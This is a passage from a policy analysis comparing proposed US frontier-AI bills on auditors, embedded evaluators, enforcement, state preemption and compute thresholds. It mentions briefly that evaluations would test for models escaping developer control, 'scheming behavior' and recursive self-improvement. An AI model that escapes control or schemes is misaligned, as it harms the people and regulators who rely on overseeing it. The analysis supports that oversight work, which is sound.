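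The developer would choose its own IVO from the licensed firms. Public companies choose their financial auditors in a similar way, and after Arthur Andersen failed to stop the fraud at Enron, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors. FRONTIER would regulate IVOs mainly through their licenses. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license if the firm lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe. The firm could defend itself on that last ground by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, which gives firms a reason to document problems.

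Lawsuits would do little to discipline a licensed IVO, because it would be immune from almost all claims over a catastrophe. The exception is for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's own willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity may be necessary to attract any firms, since no small auditor could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster.

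The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable IVO gets its license to retain one. Even if Commerce licensed a firm on the day it issued the rules, a developer could wait about 18 months from enactment before retaining one. If no firm qualified, the requirement would never take effect. The text also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

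Supporters think private firms can adapt faster than a government office. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute and for using the expertise, capacity and competitive incentives of specialist firms. Commerce would set the licensing criteria and step in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The capacity argument is reasonable if the firms attract people who would never work for the government. But IVOs would recruit from the small group of testers that CAISI depends on, and could probably pay more. Competition could just as easily reward the firm that developers find least troublesome.

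### Government testers inside the company

The SAFE AI Act would embed government evaluators in AI companies. Hashim and colleagues write that the evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The rule on internal use matters because a company can do a lot with a model it never sells, including building its next model. The July FRONTIER text also covers internal use, but through IVO assessments and through summaries that the company sends Commerce, usually every three months. An on-site evaluator could examine the model itself before the company's staff started to rely on it.

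Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors already work full time at nuclear power plants, and federal bank examiners do the same at the largest banks. An AI evaluator stationed at a company could ask for the version of a model without safeguards the same day, without going through another agency. But the government would need a separate team for every company, and evaluators who spend years in one office may adopt the company's views or hope to work there.

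Three months before he introduced the MONITOR Act, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called a similar idea, "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. But his bill relies on IVOs for testing, according to Hashim and colleagues. The two ideas are compatible, since a private auditor could also keep staff at a company.

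The SAFE draft would give CAISI the unusual power to make a company state, and keep to, limits on how fast its models' capabilities will grow or on the resources that go into them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as letting it ban fully automated AI research. These powers are meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. OpenAI's June framework opens with the same subject, as Khan points out, but would not give CAISI these powers.

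This power would turn CAISI into a regulator. A company that noticed a surprising jump in one of its models' capabilities would have to report it to the body that could cap its growth. Embedded evaluators would make the jump harder to hide, so CAISI would depend less on the company's candor. But they would not see everything, and an engineer who doubted a safeguard would have a good reason not to tell them so in casual conversation.

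### Penalties from a court or from Commerce

Under both the Great American AI Act and the July FRONTIER text, the Attorney General would sue developers for violations. If a company refused to show its IVO some training logs, for example, the IVO could refer the violation to the Attorney General and to any state attorney general who has signed up for such referrals. Government lawyers would then decide whether to sue, and would have to prove the violation in court. Under the July text, the court could fine the company up to $1 million for each day the violation lasted and order it to hand over the logs.

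A company that refused for 30 days would be fined at most $30 million, or 0.6% of the $5 billion in revenue over three years that a company must exceed to reach the top tier. For companies of this size, the court order would probably matter more than the fine.

BIS can bring a charge against a company itself, without first going to court. An administrative law judge hears the case, and a Commerce official makes the final decision. This is usually faster than going to court, and the people who decide know the subject, but one department writes the rule, brings the charge and judges it. The method has also become legally riskier since *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not fine people for fraud through its own hearings, because they had a right to a jury. Judges might not extend this ruling to a new duty to report on AI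 models, which has no close equivalent in older law, but a company facing a large fine would certainly ask them to.

The two Obernolte-Trahan texts sensibly divide the work between the Commerce Secretary and the Attorney General, so a Secretary who wanted a favor from a company could not simply drop the case against it. But both officials serve the President, which limits how independent the Attorney General's judgment can be.

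Under the July text, state attorneys general could sue for the same penalties after notifying the federal government. The federal Attorney General could then join the state's case or file a separate one over the same violations. If there were a separate federal case, the state's case would stop until it ended, and would resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. A federal Attorney General who sued first and settled for a small amount might therefore prevent the states from seeking more.

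The SAFE draft adds private liability for developers whose models take unintended actions against outsiders, so a business hacked by a runaway AI agent could seek damages without waiting for a federal official to act. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

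### Approval before release, or correction afterwards

Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, in which a company needs approval before it can release an advanced model. Under the July FRONTIER text, a company could release a new model as soon as it published a report, even on the same day, covering the model's intended uses, its risk assessments and their results. An overloaded government office would delay releases and cost companies money under licensing, while correcting problems after release leaves the public exposed to the risk until auditors catch up.

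The July text does have a faster procedure for problems found between the regular reports. Suppose an IVO decides on March 1 that a model it had found acceptable no longer is, perhaps because users have discovered that it can do much more with new tools. The IVO has seven days to tell Commerce and the company. The company then has a week to propose corrections, and the IVO has another week to judge them. The company's formal answer is due at Commerce 21 days after the company received the report, which is March 29 if everyone uses all the time allowed. If the IVO thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must instead notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model with an emergency order.

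The earlier Great American AI Act left that step to the courts. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed supporting the draft, compares the IVO's work to a crash test. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court. That protects companies from a hasty official, but a judge with no technical staff would have to decide, under time pressure, whether to believe the verifier or the company's experts.

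The think tank Third Way wants a mandatory review before release. Its paper *Check Before Launch* argues that the country already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Cars are a poor example, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the federal safety agency tests samples and orders recalls later. That system is closer to FRONTIER than to MONITOR. Medicines are a better example, because a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

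Third Way would accept either CAISI or IVOs as the reviewer, but thinks CAISI would need proper funding either way. It says the current system is ad hoc, with the White House deciding on releases through executive orders and export control directives.

According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, developers could not deploy an advanced AI system under the bill unless they took part in the Energy Department's program and handed over whatever it requested, including code, training data and model weights. A developer that complied could apparently deploy its system even after receiving an alarming result. The bill would solve CAISI's access problem but leave the decision about a dangerous model to a later law.

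### What happens to CAISI

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given CAISI a central role. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* places it within the Department of Commerce under a director appointed by the Secretary. CAISI would have evaluated AI systems, written voluntary standards, licensed the IVOs and received their audits. The op-ed in the Washington Examiner adds that CAISI would have worked with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts to define acceptable risk. CAISI would have regulated the auditors, and the attorneys general would have punished the developers. This would have separated evaluation from enforcement, but not completely, because the power to revoke an auditor's license is itself a kind of enforcement.

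*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July text, which came seven weeks later, no longer mentions CAISI and gives its licensing work to a new Under Secretary. The Secretary of Commerce could appoint this official without Senate confirmation, which every other Commerce under secretary needs. The essay treats this as a leftover from the June draft, in which the Secretary appointed CAISI's director the same way, an ordinary arrangement for that post.

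The new Under Secretary would work alongside the heads of NIST and BIS but have neither CAISI's testers nor BIS's investigators. The Secretary could lend the Under Secretary some of these staff, but the provisions on auditors and emergency orders do not require it. In an emergency, the Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could act without the Under Secretary's agreement. The July text thoroughly separates expertise from enforcement, but most of the expertise would be in private firms. If an IVO reported an imminent catastrophe and the developer's experts denied it, the government's best testers would have no assigned role in settling the dispute.

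The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the Secretary's emergency order as the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop agencies from issuing conflicting orders. It might also stop BIS from using an export rule to restrict a model for that reason, or at least give a company a basis to sue.

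Trahan's revision still relies on IVOs. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three newest bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, a regulator has to argue in each case that the risk was too high, which is much harder than showing that a company missed a standard.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving CAISI both evaluation and enforcement. CAISI could set limits on development, while the Secretary of Commerce would keep the power to block a release. Because CAISI already reports to the Secretary, there would be little separation between them unless the final bill protected the evaluators' findings from editing.

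H.R. 9363 goes furthest in the other direction. It would keep CAISI inside NIST but rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. CAISI would test models through voluntary agreements with companies and would also evaluate systems from foreign adversaries. The bill states that it gives the director no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority, but the director could take part in White House discussions of AI policy and send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

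Its confidentiality clause would do more to separate evaluation from enforcement than the ban on enforcement. If a company gave CAISI information under the bill, no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate a related activity of that company. This is the strongest protection for candid disclosure in any of the six proposals. If a developer showed CAISI that its model could help design a toxin, BIS could not rely on that disclosure to restrict the model.

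It is less clear what would happen if BIS later obtained the same document with its own subpoena. The company would argue that the ban covers the information, and BIS would argue that it covers only CAISI's copy. They would have a similar argument over CAISI's test results, because CAISI produces them but only by testing a model that the company supplied. If Congress passed H.R. 9363 with one of the regulatory bills, it would have to settle both questions, or the new regulator might have to avoid using the government's best evidence.

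The bill also allows the Secretary of Commerce to study the advantages and disadvantages of moving CAISI out of NIST, either by transferring it to another agency in the department or by making it an agency of its own. The study would include recommendations on CAISI's funding and any additional authority it should have. The Secretary would have 30 days after completing the study to send it to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

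Under the bill, the Secretary "may" conduct the study and has no deadline, so a Secretary who liked the current arrangement could ignore it. The options are also all within the Commerce Department, which the Secretary heads. A more useful version would make the study mandatory, give it to someone outside the department and include the Energy Department among the options. Still, the clause lets the Secretary recommend giving CAISI some enforcement power, even though the bill itself gives it none.

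Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Energy Department evaluate AI systems. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the department would have to start its evaluations, some of them classified, within 90 days of enactment. They would test for dangers including loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior". The department is a good candidate because its national laboratories have secure facilities, very large computers and people who understand nuclear weapons, so they could run some tests that CAISI can't easily run.

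But the Energy Department would have to build or borrow much of the experience with frontier models that CAISI already has, and 90 days is little time to do so. The department's laboratories may also want the same companies as research partners, which would bring back a version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a governance framework in October 2026. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* presents its six principles for legislation and executive action, which cover catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. If Democrats take control of the Senate, she will be well placed to influence which proposal advances, because her committee oversees the Commerce Department and would receive any study about moving CAISI.

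### What the states would keep

Much of the criticism of the June draft concerned the states. The draft would have stopped them from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though they could still have regulated how people use AI. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the draft turned a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it too weak to justify overriding the states. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper.

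The July text narrowed the ban so that it covers only new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. States would lose the power to write such rules but could help enforce the federal ones. The change satisfied some of the critics. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Trahan welcomed the support of the consumer group Public Knowledge and credited it with improving the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but noted that it still had flaws.

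*Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong essay, is less favorable to the exchange. It calls displacing laws in California, New York and Illinois a bold bet when the federal replacement might not survive review. It also criticizes the sponsors for dropping the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. An employee could be fired for reporting a danger to the Under Secretary through the bill's confidential channel. This would weaken the regulator, because an office with few investigators depends on people inside the companies to tell it where to look.

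Supporters of a single federal rule worry about the burden on developers. The bill's backers argue in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that applying its duties only to companies with very large AI spending spares smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape". Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasts the bill's uniform standards with separate rules in each state.

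The three newest bills drop that part of the bargain and leave stronger state laws in place. Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling". A developer could have federal evaluators in its offices and still owe a separate audit under state law. Companies that accepted federal oversight in July in return for one set of rules have less reason to accept it now. Trahan's revision no longer has a Republican sponsor.

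## Setting and updating compute thresholds and risk criteria

FRONTIER, the Great American AI Act and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill all cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Laws in California, New York and Illinois use the same figure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these state laws as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the figure to Biden's 2023 executive order, which set it as a default until the Commerce Department chose a better one.

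### From operations to chips

A company using chips that each perform 4×10^14 useful operations per second would need about 32,000 of them running for 90 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, or about 16,000 running for six months. Reaching the threshold takes 10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, and 90 days contain about 7.8 million seconds.

The figure of 4×10^14 above counts only useful operations, because chips spend much of their time idle, waiting for data or for other chips. Nvidia's specification for the H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, gives about 9.9×10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision. A large training run that achieves 40% of that, which is respectable, gets about 4×10^14.

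Newer chips lower the count. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 holds 72 Blackwell chips in one cabinet. Nvidia rates the cabinet at 360 petaflops (3.6×10^17 operations per second) at 16-bit precision, but that figure assumes a shortcut called sparsity that developers rarely use in training. Without sparsity, the cabinet's rating halves to 180 petaflops, or 2.5×10^15 operations per second per chip.

| Chip and precision | Maximum operations per second | Useful at 40% | Chips needed for 10^26 in 90 days |
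|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 9.9×10^14 | 4×10^14 | 32,000 |
| Blackwell (GB200), 16-bit | 2.5×10^15 | 1×10^15 | 13,000 |
| Blackwell (GB200), 8-bit | 5×10^15 | 2×10^15 | 6,400 |

The last row shows a drafting problem. The bills count "integer or floating-point operations" without mentioning precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely at 8-bit precision in 2024. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit precision performs as many operations as before, but it can cross the threshold with half the hardware.

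An outsider who knows only the number of chips and the dates has to guess the utilization. At 30%, the 32,000 H100s would perform about 7.4×10^25 operations in 90 days, which is below the threshold, and at 50% they would perform about 1.2×10^26, which is above it. An enforcing agency can therefore use chip counts and the records of cloud providers that verify their customers to decide whom to ask, but it needs the developer's own logs to prove that the developer exceeded the threshold.

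### Choosing the figure

The threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's order does not mark the point where any known danger begins. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2×10^25 operations to train GPT-4, the best-known model when Biden signed the order, so the threshold probably covered nothing then on the market. The European Union chose 10^25 for its AI Act, low enough to include GPT-4. An earlier American model bill used 10^24 for its "medium-concern" tier, which the essay *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* criticized as too low.

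The right compute threshold depends heavily on the duty it triggers, so a single number is unlikely to suit both reporting and pre-release approval. The threshold for filing a short report can be low, because covering a few harmless models adds little work. If a company must wait for approval before release, covering a harmless model by mistake delays it by months, while missing a dangerous one could do far more harm.

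FRONTIER deals with this partly by adding revenue and spending tests. Under the July U.S. House text, any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. The heavier duties begin when the company and its affiliates have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For the top tier, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Accountants can check spending more easily than operations, but these tests only apply to companies that have crossed the compute threshold. A company that spent $20 billion on many models of 9×10^25 operations each would have no duties under the bill.

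The July text also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model", which makes its treatment of open models unclear. If a startup downloads a model that another company trained with 2×10^26 operations and spends an afternoon adapting it, then on one reading the startup has trained a frontier model and owes a transparency report before release. European guidelines from July 2025 handle this better, because they generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute.

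### Commerce's first attempt

Biden's order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary defined them, the order's default thresholds applied. These included 10^26 operations for most models, 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters.

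The two main thresholds covered different companies. A cluster needs about 100,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second, so the 32,000 in the example above would take a model past 10^26 operations in three months without forming a reportable cluster. A company with a reportable cluster had to disclose the cluster's location and total computing power even if it trained nothing large.

NIST was responsible for writing guidance on testing, and BIS for collecting information from companies. NIST's AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) published draft guidance in July 2024 on how developers should manage the risk that people misuse their models. BIS surveyed companies in January 2024 under the Defense Production Act and proposed a permanent reporting rule that September.

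Under the proposal, a company would notify BIS each quarter if it had done a covered training run or acquired a covered cluster, or planned to within six months. BIS would then send questions about the company's security, its ownership of model weights and its safety test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS expected the requirement to cover no more than 15 companies. It kept the 10^26 threshold for models but raised the network speed at which connected machines count as one cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

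BIS took comments until October 11, 2024 but never issued a final rule. When Trump revoked the order, Commerce kept its survey power but was no longer told to use it on AI developers.

It was sensible for the technical body to write the testing guidance and the enforcing agency to demand the results. The weakness was that the Secretary had a duty to update the compute threshold but no deadline for doing so. Legislators still copy the default figure, although the order that created it is no longer in force.

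### Who may change the number

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, worried that a compute threshold unable to incorporate other metrics might end up covering routine AI development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training. Later laws and bills assign someone to review the threshold, but few let that person change it.

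| Law or bill | Figure | Who reviews it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | 10^26 | CAISI's director, every year from 2028 | Congress, on the draft's wording |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10^26 | Under Secretary for AI Security, at least every two years | The Under Secretary, upward only; otherwise Congress |
| S. 2938 | 10^26 | Secretary of Energy | Congress, by joint resolution |
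| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Department of Technology, every year from 2027 | The legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | A state office with rulemaking power | Probably the legislature |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | No comparable reviewer identified | The legislature, unless it delegates the power |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission, with advice from a scientific panel | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |

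The sponsors of the June draft seem to have intended a broader power than the one they wrote. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the Secretary of Commerce could issue rules "updating key statutory definitions". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* lists what those rules may include, such as the thresholds and methods companies use to assess catastrophic risk, but the list omits the compute figure. CAISI's director would only recommend changes to that figure in annual reports to Congress, after consulting academics, companies and open-source developers and considering whether a company can tell if the law applies to it. The whole section would expire three years after enactment. If Congress had passed the bill at the end of 2026, it would have received two of these reports before the section lapsed.

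FRONTIER's Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The official must aim for a level that covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let a company build an equally capable model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The Under Secretary could publish that conclusion, but could then only ask Congress to act on it.

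The best defense of the upward-only rule is that it keeps a regulator from gradually extending its reach to small companies. The threshold also has to rise as everybody uses more compute if Congress wants to watch only the few most advanced developers. But if Congress wants to cover every model that could help with a biological weapon, the threshold may have to come down, since that capability doesn't become less dangerous when more companies have it. FRONTIER's criteria describe the goal of covering every dangerous model, but its powers fit the goal of watching a few advanced developers.

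S. 2938 is stricter still. Biometric Update reports that the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of a covered system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Such a resolution must pass both chambers and normally needs the President's signature, so changing the definition would be about as hard as passing a new law.

In California, the Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Lawmakers had considered letting the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but they removed that power as a concession to the bill's opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). New York's law includes rulemaking power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. General rulemaking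 power doesn't normally let an agency change a number in the statute itself, so New York's office may be better able to clarify how companies count operations than to change the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum mentions no equivalent procedure in Illinois.

The European arrangement is the most flexible. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities that create systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, based on factors such as the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. The Commission can change the threshold itself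 by adopting a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months, or six if either extends the period.

An American version would be easy to draft. CAISI could send a formal alert about a model under the compute threshold, and the enforcing agency would have to decide within a fixed time whether to designate it. The alert wouldn't bind anyone, but the agency could no longer say that the model was outside its jurisdiction. The main drawback is uncertainty for smaller developers, who might learn after training that the law covers them.

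### Why training compute is becoming a weaker measure

The oldest reason to update compute thresholds is that algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modeling had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer would need only an eighth as much compute for the same performance after two years, the longest interval between FRONTIER's reviews. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues, and by then the compute needed would have fallen to about a fifth.

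A regulator can't simply apply that discount every year, though. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements and found that most brought only small gains. Much of the total gain came from changes that help more as compute grows, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Progress for small models had been far slower than the earlier estimate implied. CAISI would therefore need to measure efficiency at several model sizes, because an average from the largest models could badly overstate progress in small ones.

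Developers have also moved more of their training to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. DeepSeek's R1 paper (2025) reports that reinforcement learning alone raised the score of the company's V3 model on a difficult high-school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that earlier training took about 3.3×10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold.

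The bills count this later training, but the rule of thumb works less well for it. Producing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes about four more, so the factor of six can be far off for a developer that generates many attempts and learns from only a few. Companies can also continue reinforcement learning for months after the first training run, so they may lose one of the main advantages of a compute threshold, which is knowing in advance when they will cross it.

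Newer models do not always use more training compute than the ones they replace. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because the company had focused on post-training a smaller model.

The computation people use after training also affects risk. Suppose again that a model breaks into a practice network in 3 of 100 attempts. An attacker who can see whether each attempt worked can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. The training compute figure is the same however many attempts a user makes. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers has a similar effect, and no threshold in the American bills counts that extra computation.

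Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, may be the hardest problem for a compute threshold. DeepSeek used R1 to produce most of some 800,000 training examples and trained several smaller models on them. One 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on the same mathematics contest, compared with 47% when DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same small model. The distilled model gained much of the benefit of R1's training, but a threshold that counts only the operations used to train the smaller model leaves out those used to train R1.

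Lawmakers have tried to close this gap. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The European AI Act counts the computation a provider uses to generate synthetic training data. Both rules depend on knowing where the training data came from, which a company that copied a competitor's model has good reason to hide.

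Compute is still useful because a company knows roughly how much it plans to use, and only a handful of developers use very large amounts. It is a decent basis for deciding who must report and whose models CAISI should test first. However, crossing a compute threshold is a poor reason to block a release, and it is even worse to assume that a model below the threshold is safe.

An older bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, partly combined the two approaches. It covered models above 10^26 operations that were either broadly capable or designed for fields such as biology and hacking. The Commerce Department would have sent Congress any recommended changes to this definition at least every two years, based on what models could do.

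### What capability criteria would require of CAISI

FRONTIER defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct by the model, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. Nobody can test for this risk directly, so CAISI would have to identify tasks that a model must be able to do before it could contribute to such harm.

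To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators could ask two groups of people with basic training to plan the same laboratory procedure, using a harmless substitute for the pathogen. One group would have the model and the other only a search engine. Even a large difference between the groups would not show how many people might die, but an enforcing agency could decide beforehand that a difference of a certain size requires stronger safeguards.

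A usable criterion must specify which tools the model gets, how many attempts it may make, how much computation it may use per attempt, and how hard testers must try to get past its safeguards. Otherwise a company could pass without testing its model thoroughly. CAISI would also have to repeat the tests when developers release better tools.

The criterion also needs a rule for uncertainty. Suppose it requires action if a model succeeds in at least 5% of attempts. Fifty straight failures would not clearly rule that out, because a model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 50 attempts about 8% of the time (0.95^50). Testers need 59 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%. If each attempt takes a day, the nine extra attempts could use up a good part of a 30-day review. Someone must decide whether the company or the public bears the risk if time runs out before the result is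 clear.

CAISI would have to keep many of the test questions secret, since a developer could train on published ones, and it would need to replace any that leaked. It could also maintain a set of reference models with known results, much as NIST sells laboratories reference materials for checking their instruments. A licensed auditor whose results on a reference model didn't match the known ones would have a problem with its method.

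This would be especially helpful under FRONTIER, because the bill divides responsibility for the criteria among several parties. Large developers identify their own risk thresholds, and private auditors propose the benchmarks. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for company frameworks, reviews those requirements at least once a year and approves each auditor's plan. Two auditors could therefore use different tests on similar models and reach opposite conclusions. The June draft handled this more simply by letting the Secretary set common risk thresholds and methods by regulation, in consultation with CAISI's director, though this authority would have expired after three years.

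A compute threshold can apply from the day a law takes effect, but some risk criteria, such as a limit on recursive self-improvement, might take years to develop. Khan describes OpenAI's proposal to make CAISI the government's leading institution for measuring recursive self-improvement. To set a limit, CAISI would first need to know how fast a company's research went without AI help, and then separate the effect of AI from that of more staff and chips. Only the companies have the records needed to do this.

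### When a number becomes a rule

Federal agencies make most of their binding rules through "notice and comment". Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments from anyone, responds to the important ones and publishes a final rule, usually at least 30 days before it takes effect. The process often takes a year or more. Policy statements and interpretations of existing rules are exempt, which tempts agencies to label a numerical threshold "guidance" to avoid the process.

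Courts decide whether a threshold is binding by looking at how the agency treats it, whatever the agency calls it. The Food and Drug Administration once set an "action level" for aflatoxin, a poison produced by mold, announcing that it would act against corn containing more than 20 parts per billion. It did not go through notice and comment. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the agency had treated the level as binding and should have gone through notice and comment.

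*Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996) is even closer to the problem of AI thresholds. Hoctor dealt in lions and tigers and had a six-foot fence around his property. A regulation required sound enclosures, and an internal memo interpreted this to mean a fence of at least eight feet for dangerous animals. The court refused to enforce the memo because the eight-foot minimum, though perhaps sensible, could not be derived from the regulation's words, which fit seven or nine feet equally well. Interpreting "high cyber capability" to mean success in 5% of attempts would have the same weakness.

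CAISI can publish a danger level without notice and comment because the level is voluntary advice. If BIS announced that it would restrict every model above that level, BIS would be making a rule. CAISI's measurement of a particular model is evidence in a decision about that model.

Notice and comment is also hard to reconcile with secret tests. Since *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), courts have expected agencies to disclose the main technical data behind a proposed rule so that people can criticize it. An AI regulator could probably withhold the individual questions if it published the danger level, the method and the results from older models, but it would risk a lawsuit if it withheld the method too.

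BIS can change a threshold in its export regulations very quickly. The Export Control Reform Act gives these regulations an unusual exemption from notice and comment and from most court review under the Administrative Procedure Act. When BIS placed controls on model weights in January 2025, using 10^26 operations as one of its tests, it issued the rule first and took comments afterwards. FRONTIER, by contrast, requires notice and comment for every regulation and then another 180 days before a new coverage threshold takes effect, so a change would probably take well over a year.

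### How far an agency may hand over the choice

Congress can let an agency set a threshold if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the choice. The Supreme Court read that requirement generously in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), and FRONTIER's instructions to the Under Secretary would very likely satisfy it. Clear wording has mattered more since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), when the Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The Court still accepted in that case that Congress may expressly authorize an agency to define a term. If Congress wants CAISI or BIS to be able to redefine "frontier model", it should say so in the bill's text rather than in an FAQ.

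In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), an appeals court held that an agency can usually delegate its power to its own subordinates but needs clear permission from Congress to delegate it to an outside body. The agency may still ask outsiders for facts and advice. If a law gives the Secretary of Commerce the power to set thresholds, the Secretary can probably assign it to CAISI's director. If the law gives that power to the head of BIS, a BIS rule adopting "whatever level CAISI sets" would be open to challenge, because CAISI is not subordinate to BIS.

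In *Consumers' Research*, the Court allowed a private company to calculate figures for the Federal Communications Commission because the commission kept the final decision. An IVO, as a private auditor, could propose a benchmark on the same basis if the Under Secretary really reviewed it.

Congress could give CAISI binding power directly, but the Constitution limits how independent its director could be. Under the Affordable Care Act, insurers must cover preventive services that a task force of outside medical experts recommends. *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) upheld the arrangement because the Secretary of Health and Human Services could remove the experts at will and review their recommendations before they took effect. A CAISI director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would need similar supervision to set binding danger levels. The law could still require the Secretary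 of Commerce to explain in writing any decision to overrule the director and to publish both positions.

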